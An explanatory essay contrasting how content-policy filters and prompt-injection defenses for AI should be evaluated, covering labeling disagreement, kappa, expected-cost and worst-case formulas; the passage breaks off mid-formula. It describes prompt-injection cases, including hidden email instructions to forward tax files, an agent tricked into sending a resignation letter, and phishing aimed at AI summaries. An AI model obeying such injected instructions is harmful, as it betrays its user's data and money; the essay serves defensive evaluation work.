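# Why content-policy filters and security defenses for AI need different evaluation standards

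## What policy filters and security defenses are

Content-policy filters and security defenses are two kinds of safeguard that companies build into AI products. A policy filter checks whether content breaks a set of rules, written or unwritten, about what people may post, ask for or receive. A social network runs one over its users' posts, and a shop with a customer-service chatbot may run one over the chatbot's answers. A security defense is meant to stop an attacker from making an AI system do something that its user, or the business operating it, does not want. Many security defenses are also filters, which scan incoming text for signs of an attack, so the two safeguards can look much the same from outside.

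### How a filter decides

A policy filter uses a classifier, today usually a neural network trained on labeled examples, to score how likely an input is to be unacceptable. The input might be a post, a question to a chatbot or the chatbot's draft reply. The filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold the operator has chosen. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters for chatbots, describes them as usually placed either before the model, where they check the user's message, or after it, where they check the reply. When a chatbot's filter blocks something, the user gets a stock refusal.

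Commercial products often replace the numerical score with a few grades. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a manual from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a classifier that grades its confidence that a text is, say, hateful as "none", "low", "medium" or "high". The customer then picks a filter "strength", and a higher strength means a lower threshold for blocking. At low strength the filter blocks only text graded "high", and at high strength it blocks everything except text graded "none".

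A filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is acceptable input that it blocks, and a false negative is unacceptable input that it lets through. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules (the counts are invented):

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable posts | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 40 (false positives) | 860 | 900 |
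| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of blocked posts that were unacceptable, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unacceptable posts that the filter blocked, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it blocked, 40 out of 900, or about 4%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.73. Accuracy is less useful because this filter classifies 94% of the posts correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would still classify 90% correctly.

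Lowering the threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision. With a lower threshold, the same filter might catch 90 of the 100 bad posts but also block 150 good ones, reducing its precision to 38%. These calculations also assume that someone has already sorted the thousand posts correctly into the two rows.

### A post that divides two moderators

Suppose a town's online forum bans "personal attacks on private individuals" but allows "criticism of businesses". A tenant posts that everyone on Mill Street should know Peter Hale is a parasite, and that nobody should pay him until he fixes the heating.

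One moderator removes the post because Hale is a named man who lives in the town, and "parasite" is aimed at him and has nothing to do with the heating. Another leaves it up because Hale lets flats for a living, the complaint concerns his trade, and tenants have called landlords worse for centuries. Neither has misread the post or the rule, but the forum's owners haven't said whether a landlord with three flats counts as a private individual. A policy filter still has to classify the post, and whether its decision counts as an error depends on which moderator labeled the test. Mistakes in either direction do harm, since a false positive silences a tenant with a cold flat and a false negative leaves Hale to read the abuse.

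Some developers design their filters to allow for this kind of disagreement. Qwen3Guard, a family of filters from the Chinese company Alibaba, labels content as safe, unsafe or "controversial". Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the filter's average score over public benchmarks (standard test sets), using whichever mode scored better on each. This somewhat overstates the filter's performance. It also suggests that the benchmarks' makers drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places, since otherwise the same mode would have scored better on all of them.

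The right decision also depends on the policy, even when the content stays the same. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that draws on more than 150 official policy documents, points out that "privacy violation" has different meanings on social media and in a personnel department. The performance of the 19 filters it tested varied widely across domains. Meta's LlamaGuard 4, for example, had an F1 score of 0.84 on cybersecurity content and 0.05 on content that the EU's AI Act covers. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) keeps an image fixed and changes the policy. The models it tested could often spot a risky-looking picture, but they did not consistently revise their decision when the policy changed.

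Despite these difficulties, policy filters have the advantage that most authors don't try to evade them, although spammers and a few others do. The tenant, for example, was writing to the neighbors and probably never thought about the filter.

### An email written to get through

Security defenses matter most for agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalog of attacks on AI, describes agents as working in a loop: the model's output goes to a tool, the tool's result goes back into the model's input, and the model uses it to choose the next step. Agents are now a consumer product. In December 2026, OpenAI extended its agents, called Dots, to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot can detect that a television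 its owner recently bought has dropped in price, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, start a refund request. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that US subscribers can approve purchases by their Dots, and that Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

Now suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize their unread messages. One is from an attacker and contains instructions, hidden from the user, for the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to the attacker's address. If the assistant complies, the attacker gets the documents, and the user may not notice for weeks.

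This attack is called prompt injection. It places instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the tax documents as a hypothetical case and also describes a working demonstration. OpenAI had trained a model to search for attacks on the company's browser agent, and one attack it found was an email placed in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

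Criminals have begun to try the same approach. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed. Each email contained an ordinary lure for the human recipient and hidden text that could make an AI assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority, which could lead an employee to wire money to the attacker.

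Such attacks are possible because of how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares them with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model, however, receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give the user's words more weight, or mark the email as data, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and warns buyers against products that claim to "stop" it.

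A defense for the email assistant might be a classifier that scans each message before the assistant reads it, or a rule that the assistant may not send anything until the user approves. In either case, judging the result does not require two moderators, because the user neither asked for nor wanted the tax documents to go to a stranger.

A few outcomes are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an apartment listing that manipulates an agent into recommending it over better ones. Someone who saw only the recommendation might attribute it to poor judgment. Inputs can be even harder to classify. An email asking for staff records could come from a thief or from the personnel department, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-made attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

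Unlike the tenant, the attacker plans around the filter. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest in which participants had to write an email that would make a stranger's AI assistant take an action the stranger had not requested. The organizers told participants which defenses were in use so that they could tailor each email to the defense it had to get past. Real attackers usually know less, but they can learn by trying again, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

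### Jailbreaks, and who gets hurt

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make a model produce something its developer has told it to refuse. If the jailbreak succeeds, the user gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on other people, such as the targets of a fraud the model helped plan, or on the developer's reputation. In a prompt injection, the victim is normally the user or the user's employer. NIST makes a similar distinction when it classifies attacks by their aim. It separates "misuse enablement", in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on a system, from attacks that turn a system against its intended purpose or extract private information.

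People don't use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" consistently. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and he objected that an earlier edition of the NIST catalog, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, made the same mistake by filing jailbreaks under prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because a company that buys protection against one may get very little against the other. Jailbreaks also don't fit neatly under either policy filters or security defenses, because the rule at issue is often a content policy with disputed edges, as in the landlord case, but the user is working hard to get around it.

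### Why people confuse them

The invented table is useful only if someone has labeled the posts correctly and the posts resemble those the filter will receive next month. Correct labels are the harder condition to meet for a policy filter, because careful people dispute them. Next month's posts will probably look much like this month's, since most authors are not trying to beat the filter. Labeling is usually easy for a security defense, because the bad outcome is plain. But an attacker writes next month's emails to get through, perhaps after finding out which of this month's failed, so a filter's average score on old attacks is a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

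Despite this difference, vendors sell both safeguards under one name, "guardrails". AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes a single menu with six categories of harmful content: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and "prompt attack", which covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each category has the same choice of filter strengths. This choice makes sense for insults, because a political forum can reasonably allow more rudeness than a children's site. But every business wants to block prompt injections, so the setting for prompt attacks adjusts how many harmless messages the customer will lose in order to catch more attacks.

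Qwen3Guard has a similar set of categories. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists all nine, with "jailbreak" alongside copyright violation and politically sensitive topics. The study used the jailbreak label to detect prompt injection. It also used GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a model that normally labels content according to whatever written policy the customer supplies.

Policy filters and security defenses also overlap in the models and metrics they use. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, compares ten detectors of prompt injection, all small text classifiers of the kind also used to recognize spam or abuse. The test set contained 11,250 emails with injected instructions and about as many harmless prompts, and the article reports precision, recall and F1, as a test of a policy filter would. Deepset caught nearly every attack, but its precision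 was 0.64, which implies that it also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Sentinel had an F1 score of 0.87 on the emails but only 0.03 when the attacks were in tables of data.

Those numbers are a reasonable way to rule out weak detectors, but they are a less reliable guide to how a detector would perform in a real inbox. The harmless examples came from WildGuardMix, a dataset built for content moderation, so they were chatbot prompts rather than the invoices and meeting requests that an email assistant reads. The attacks were also a fixed set, and nobody rewrote an email after a detector caught it.

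## Deciding which standard a filter has to meet

A forum's owners can accept daily mistakes from a policy filter if the total harm stays low, so the right measure for the filter is the expected harm from its mistakes on the inputs it normally receives. A security defense may handle ten thousand emails correctly and still be a failure because the next one costs the user their savings. The right measure for the defense is therefore the damage from the worst input an attacker can find within a stated budget.

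### The two standards as formulas

For a policy filter $f$, the expected cost per input is

$$C(f) = \pi \, m \, c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi) \, w \, c_{\text{block}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of incoming posts that break the policy, $m$ is the share of those posts that the filter lets through (one minus its recall), and $w$ is the false positive rate. The operator sets $c_{\text{miss}}$, the cost of letting through one bad post, and $c_{\text{block}}$, the cost of blocking one good one. The first term of the sum is the cost of misses, and the second is the cost of wrongful blocks. Multiplying the sum by the number of posts gives the total cost.

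Every term is an average over ordinary traffic, so it hardly matters if the filter always misjudges some odd kind of post that turns up only once a year.

For a security defense, the corresponding formula is

$$W(f, B) = \max_{a \in A(B)} \; s_f(a) \, L(a)$$

$B$ is the attacker's budget, which covers money, time, the number of attempts and knowledge of the defense. $A(B)$ is the set of attacks possible with that budget. An attack $a$ can be a single email or a campaign of several hundred. $s_f(a)$ is the probability that $a$ gets past the defense, and $L(a)$ is the damage if it does. "Max" means that only the largest value counts.

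This second formula does not include the share of incoming messages that are attacks. It makes no difference whether one email in a thousand is malicious or one in ten million, because the attacker chooses what to send and can study $f$ first. The attacker may send only emails that exploit a weakness ordinary mail would expose once a century.

A claim that a defense withstands attack has to state how many attempts the attacker gets, because an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually get past nearly any defense that works by recognizing attacks. A vendor's report that a product withstood testing is incomplete unless it gives the number of attempts and what the testers knew.

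$W$ also doesn't count false positives, so a defense that blocked all mail would get a perfect score. Evaluators need a separate limit on how many harmless emails a defense blocks, which they can measure on ordinary mail, as they would for a policy filter.

### One "99%" filter, two jobs

Suppose a filter correctly classifies 99% of unacceptable inputs and 99% of acceptable ones. A forum runs it over a million posts, of which 10,000 (1%) violate the policy. The filter removes 9,900 of the violations and misses 100. It also wrongly removes 1% of the 990,000 acceptable posts, which is another 9,900. Its precision is therefore 50%, meaning that half of the posts it removes are acceptable.

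Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The filter makes 10,000 mistakes in all, the same number the forum would make without it by leaving up every violation. If a missed violation and a wrongful removal do equal harm, the filter doesn't reduce the total harm. If a missed violation is ten times as harmful, the total falls from 100,000 units to 10,900, and the owners should probably keep the filter. They can also repair some of the damage by restoring posts on appeal and removing missed violations when readers complain.

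Now put a filter with the same 99% in front of an email assistant, where it stops 99 of every 100 attempted prompt injections. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt succeeds, here 0.01. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
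|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

An attacker who can send 300 emails will almost certainly get at least one past the 99% filter, and one is enough to steal the user's tax documents. The forum's 100 missed posts, by contrast, were separate small harms scattered among a million posts.

### When the attempts are not independent

Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction.

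Published tests mostly come out below it. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent against Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that revises its attacks as it goes. A single attempt succeeded 0.7% of the time. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 17.5% of the time, where independence would have predicted about 75%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for the same model on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for two newer models. They show the same pattern:

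| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The most likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others, so extra attempts on the hard ones achieve little. Similar attempts also tend to fail for the same reason, so fifty wordings of the same idea may be closer to one attempt than to fifty.

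Learning has the opposite effect, because someone who finds out why an attempt failed can write a better one. The fiftieth attempt may therefore be far more likely to succeed than the first. Shade learns in this way, and its total still came out below the prediction, so the measured rate is the net result of two opposing effects. The table doesn't show that the formula always overestimates the risk.

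Outcomes are least independent when an attacker reuses something that works. Suppose an attacker emails a thousand people who all use the same assistant, and each email has a 1% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, about ten people lose their data. But if the attacker sends everyone the same email, and its success depends only on the wording, then either nearly everyone is safe or nearly everyone loses their data. A sensible attacker would open an account with the assistant, try different wordings on it and send out only one that worked, so the success rate against the thousand recipients would be far higher than 1%.

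The person who finds an attack also doesn't have to be the one who uses it. In Holterhoff and Willison's *A RedMonk Conversation*, an interview from late 2023, Willison points out that the finder can save it for later, sell it or post it online, where thousands of people may use it at once.

A case from August 2026 shows how far an average can be from the worst attack. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier checks each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic hired an outside company to test it with 720 attempted prompt injections across 72 scenarios (a scenario is a user's task, a setting and an attacker's goal), and none succeeded. Within three weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time, Willison reported. The attack exploited the environment in which the agent ran its code. Willison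 later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. The 720 failures may have been a fair result for the attacks the testers tried, but $A(B)$ includes everything the attacker can do, including attacks outside the testers' categories.

### Five questions

An evaluator can decide which standard applies by asking who writes the input, what the writer gains if it gets past the filter, whether the writer can retry, whether the operator can tolerate one failure, and whether reasonable people disagree about the right answer.

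A writer who has something to gain and can keep trying will drift toward whatever the filter misses, so last month's error rate will no longer predict next month's. If a single failure would be a disaster, the average is the wrong measure even when it is accurate. Disagreement about the right answers favors the expected-cost standard, because nobody can search for a filter's worst mistake before deciding what counts as a mistake.

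| | Who writes it? | Gain from passing | Can they retry? | Is one failure tolerable? | Is the answer disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Ordinary users, mostly | Usually little | Yes, but few bother | Usually | Often |
| Spam | Spammers | A little money per message | Yes, by the million | Usually | Seldom |
| Personal data | Staff and customers, by accident | Nothing | They have no reason to | Depends on the data | Sometimes |
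| Prompt injection | An attacker | Someone else's data or money | Yes | Often not | Seldom |

Hate speech belongs under expected cost, and the last column is the hardest to answer for it. Willison gives the example of a lecturer who wants a chatbot to write a racist poem to show students how bad such poems are. People disagree about whether the chatbot should write it, but, as Willison says, even people who want the poem don't want the model to give their private data to strangers. If a group organizes to get abuse past the filter, the answers about gain and retries change, and the filter then has to meet both standards.

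Spam is a useful test of the questions because they don't all point to the same standard. Spammers write for profit and retry constantly, as attackers do. But one advertisement in an inbox wastes only a few seconds of its reader's time, so a mail provider can add up the misses and aim for a low total. The provider has to measure them on current spam, because last year's would make the filter look better than it is. A low total is no longer enough if an AI assistant also reads the inbox, because a single missed email with hidden instructions added might lead the assistant to forward private files.

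Personal-data detection usually guards against accidental leaks. An employee pastes a customer's details into a chatbot to get help with a letter, and a filter removes the name and phone number before the text is sent. The employee isn't trying to beat the filter and would probably be glad of the correction, so expected cost is the right standard, although $c_{\text{miss}}$ may be very large for medical records. People may also disagree about whether some details, such as a work email address, count as personal. But some companies will use the same detector to stop an agent from leaking data after a prompt injection. The attacker can then tell the agent to disguise the data before sending it, so the detector's success rate on accidental leaks is very weak evidence of how well it will stop these attacks.

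Whether a defense against prompt injection has to meet the worst-case standard depends on what the system can do. For an assistant with access to private files, it does. David C describes a recruiter's tool that scores job applications, and a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the tool to approve them. This is also prompt injection, but if a person interviews everyone the tool approves, one success wastes an hour of the company's time. The recruiter could reasonably accept a filter that catches 99% of these attempts, at least until the trick spread and half the applicants were using it.

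### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has argued since 2022 that no such percentage is good enough for security. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that guardrail vendors boast of catching 95% of attacks, which is "very much a failing grade" in web security. He also rejects 99%, because attackers will keep looking until they find an attack that gets through.

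Willison (2025) uses SQL injection, an older attack on databases, to answer the common objection that no security measure is perfect, so one that works 99% of the time must be worth having. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. If a programmer forgets to use one, someone can report the mistake, and fixing it restores complete protection. Willison writes that if this protection worked only 99% of the time, no activity that relies on a database would be safe.

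A more sophisticated objection comes from *The Economist*, which argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should learn from the builders of Victorian bridges. Those builders couldn't trust their iron, so they used more of it than they needed, and many of the bridges are still standing. Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, mostly accepts this as a way to think about unpredictable software but rejects it for security. The analogy does fail there, because redundancy works well when faults occur at random, and much less well when an attacker is looking for an input that triggers all of them together.

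Willison is right that a 99% filter fails against an attacker who can try freely and needs only one success, as the repeated-attempt formula confirms. His comparison with databases shows only that nobody should accept 99% when 100% is available. For prompt injection, 100% isn't available, and Willison has never claimed otherwise. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) contrasts it with SQL injection, which he knew how to beat. He therefore recommends limiting what the agent can do, usually by removing its means of sending data out, rather than looking for a better filter.

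David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, partly accepts the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In both attacks, a system treats data as instructions, whether the data is text in a candidate's CV or input to a database query. But a language model has no built-in boundary between data and instructions, so it has no equivalent of the parameterized query. David C therefore considers the comparison dangerous, because engineers who know how to fix SQL injection may assume that prompt injection has a similar fix.

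David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that is tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so its owners have to manage a risk they can't remove.

The history of SQL injection also complicates Willison's argument. According to David C, these attacks first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of break-ins. Many programmers didn't use the available defense, so it protected far fewer than 100% of websites even though it works 100% of the time when used.

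### What a partial defense can buy

David C still thinks making attacks harder is worthwhile, for example by marking outside text as data. A list of forbidden phrases is less promising, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C also recommends logging what the system does, including its failed attempts to use tools, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failures may reveal them.

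The best argument for partial defenses is that a filter that stops 99% of attempts forces the attacker to make more of them, and somebody may notice. If the operator cuts off a sender after ten failures, that sender's chance of success is about 10%, compared with 95% over 300 attempts. If the filter let through only 0.1% of attempts, the chance with the same cutoff would be 1%.

Partial defenses also make attacks more expensive. If each attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a success costs about $k/p$ on average. At ten cents per attempt, a 99% filter raises the cost of a success to ten dollars, and a 99.9% filter raises it to a hundred. Neither is enough to protect a bank account, which may hold far more than that. But if each attempt takes an hour of skilled work worth fifty dollars, the same improvement raises the cost from 5,000 dollars to 50,000, and many attackers will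 look for an easier target. These figures overstate the protection when an attack can be reused, because the attacker can spread the cost of one working attack over a thousand victims.

Some recent results suggest that attacks have become much harder. In June 2026, Willison described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an AI assistant to try to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. A month later, Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Willison accepts that the AI companies' training is working, but he still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by a more skilled attacker. Schneier similarly thinks that preventing prompt injection in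 general is impossible, even though companies are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

A partial defense can also stop helping when an attacker can try many times. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on operating a computer, its added safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attempt by a third, from 28.4% to 18.9%. But an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 85.7% of the time without the safeguards and 92.9% of the time with them, so a buyer who saw only the single-attempt figures would overestimate the protection. (These percentages fit a test with only 14 scenarios, in which case the increase is a single scenario and may well be chance.) The same safeguards halved the 200-attempt rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from 28.6% to 14.3%. For Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, which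 is a real improvement but still lets the attacker succeed more often than not.

Anthropic doesn't treat a low attack success rate as a pass. In a November 2025 post about its browser extension, it reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%, but said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

The low number of known prompt injection incidents doesn't show whether partial defenses are enough. In August 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first for the third year running. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says the count is low because companies spend substantial amounts of money on preventing attacks, which would suggest that partial defenses help. But the count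 would also be low if few criminals had tried yet, or if the victims hadn't noticed. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attack will eventually get through.

An attack on a company may succeed before long. If the company uses the better filter, which lets through 0.1% of attacks, and cuts off each sender after ten failures, any one attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding. If 200 attackers try in a year, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. The company can accept that risk if a success means a misleading summary of somebody's inbox. If it means a payment to a stranger, the assistant should not be able to make payments on its own.

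## Policy filters: what counts as a correct decision

To apply the expected-cost formula to a policy filter, an evaluator has to know which of the filter's decisions were mistakes. That requires a set of real posts, each labeled with the correct decision. People have to supply these labels, and how they do it can change a filter's score by tens of points.

### Writing the policy and choosing the posts

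The evaluator first needs a written policy that two strangers would apply the same way. Large platforms' policies are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and 26,298 in Meta's. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small labeling model, attributes this length to platforms mostly forbidding their front-line reviewers to use discretion, so policy writers try to settle every edge case in advance and tell reviewers when to pass a post to a specialist.

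Detailed rules help models too. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only short definitions of Bluesky's labels, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%.

The town forum's moderators disagreed about the landlord Peter Hale. The forum's owners could add to their policy that anyone who rents out a home counts as a business when the complaint is about the home. That would settle whether tenants may criticize Hale, but not whether "parasite" counts as criticism. However many rules the owners add, it will still be unclear how the policy applies to some posts.

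The evaluator next chooses posts for the test set. A random sample has the same mix as real traffic but contains few violations. In 1,000 random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged only 27 unsafe. Evaluators therefore add user-reported posts and posts that resemble known violations. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) describe a more systematic method used at the image-sharing site. They divide images into 256 clusters by content, check how many clusters the test set covers, and use a model to pick new images unlike those already in it. A set built this way has many more hard cases than real traffic, so the evaluator should keep the random sample separate for estimating costs.

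### Labeling the posts independently

At least two people should label every post without seeing each other's answers or the filter's. The evaluator then measures how often they agree. When nearly all posts are acceptable, a raw percentage has the same weakness as accuracy: two people who approved everything without reading it would always agree. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

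Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the labelers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each flags a post. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Agreement between labelers depends heavily on the kind of post. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues published ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the researchers labeled 100 posts as a pilot, discussed their disagreements and wrote a shared codebook. They then labeled the full set separately. They settled 21 of their 31 disagreements on the random posts through discussion, and a third researcher decided all the others. The kappas below are estimates from the published counts, and assume that each labeler flagged about as many posts as were flagged in the final labels.

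| Group (1,000 posts each) | Judged unsafe | Disagreements | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 31 | 0.4 |
| Posts Bluesky had flagged | 83.7% | 163 | 0.4 |
| Similar posts it had not flagged | 34.6% | 120 | 0.7 |
| Posts by verified organizations | 0% | 0 | undefined |

Kappa for the whole set was 0.81, which the researchers call substantial. It is that high partly because the set mixes very different kinds of posts, including a thousand harmless ones from news agencies, universities and similar sources. The labelers agreed on 97% of the random posts, but they disagreed about more posts (31) than they finally judged unsafe (27). Most disagreements across the whole set were about rudeness, intolerance or threats.

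Agreement was even lower on posts that two of the better models had labeled differently. Two researchers judged which model had made the better decision, and their kappa was 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the researchers agreed only 40% of the time. This makes it harder to choose between two good filters, because they mostly agree on the easy posts and the difference between their scores comes largely from posts that people dispute.

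The labelers were also not Bluesky's moderators, and they judged each post without the conversation around it, which can determine whether a reply is rude. The 346 unsafe posts in the third group are treated as violations that Bluesky missed, but some may be posts that Bluesky's staff would have had reasons to allow.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Pinterest checks for this with a "golden set" of posts labeled by specialists in its policies. If ordinary reviewers disagree with each other, Tian and colleagues suspect an unclear policy or poor training. If they agree with each other but not with the specialists, they have probably all misunderstood the same rule. Adding reviewers helps somewhat. On adult content, the majority vote of three was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer.

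A labeling process can also produce agreement artificially. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system for which 20 senior moderators label posts in rounds. A random 10% of each round gets a double-blind review, and the moderators revise the labels until agreement exceeds 95%. This is a good way to catch carelessness, but the revised labels no longer show how often the moderators disagreed, so an evaluator should keep the original answers.

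When an evaluator can't get two labels for every post, it is safer to choose the posts to double-check at random than to check only those the filter is unsure about. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns against relying on the filter's uncertainty, because a model can be confident about posts that people disagree on. For example, it may be most confident about satire or reclaimed slurs.

### Why labelers disagree

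Annotators can disagree because of labeling mistakes, unclear rules or different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) argues for better training to address mistakes, better wording for unclear rules, and deliberation about whose views should count when values differ.

One study examined 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people who were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something vile, even though the reply was harmless. Others marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of objecting. These raters had found a gap in the policy, since the instructions didn't clearly cover such replies.

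In another conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues present this disagreement as a difference in values, without claiming that age caused it. But the chatbot changed the subject here too, so the disagreement could also come from an unclear rule. The researchers accept that the boundary between unclear rules and differing values is blurry, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

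An evaluator can often find out why labelers disagree by talking to them. A moderator who hadn't noticed that the forum post named Hale will change the label once someone points it out. Two moderators who read "private individual" differently need a definition. If they still disagree about whether landlords deserve protection from insults, their values differ, and the forum's owners have to choose. The moderator who loses the argument can still apply the rule, so the labels can be clear even when people disagree about the policy's merits. People often can't explain their own decisions accurately, so Oesterling and colleagues inferred each rater's unwritten rules from the labels.

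Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analyzed 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed roughly one in seven cases. Nearly half of these disputes involved a bot, and people were often correcting its crude keyword filter rather than disagreeing about values or wording. One bot removed a comment as racist for containing "fellow europoor here".

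Trolling, harassment and hate speech made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, while formatting and spam were rarely disputed. Most of the communities were political or otherwise contentious, so one in seven may be too high for Reddit as a whole. Disputed cases were also hard for models. The best model Alipour and colleagues tested had an F1 score, averaged over approvals and removals, of about 0.51 on disputed cases and 0.61 on undisputed ones. Guessing would score roughly 0.5.

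### Settling a disagreement

A labeling mistake needs only a corrected label. If a rule is unclear, the policy's owners should revise it and relabel every post it affects, or some labels will follow the old reading and some the new. For a rare kind of post, it may be enough for a senior moderator to choose one answer and record the reason, so that similar posts get the same treatment.

Majority vote is cheaper, but it can hide a consistent minority view. Oesterling and colleagues found that, for most demographic groups, the content the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe followed recognizable patterns.

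Sometimes a case can't be decided because a fact is missing. A picture of an injury may be acceptable in a medical lesson but break the rules if someone posts it to shock people. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels such cases "underdetermined", and they make up 1,248 of the 2,166 cases in its benchmark of image-and-text posts. The correct response is to ask for the missing context.

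At other times the facts are complete, but more than one answer is reasonable. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) keeps every annotator's label and compares models with the whole range of human judgments. Another approach is to record a set of acceptable answers for each post. If $A(x_i)$ is the set for post $x_i$, and $f(x_i)$ is the filter's decision, the score over $n$ posts is

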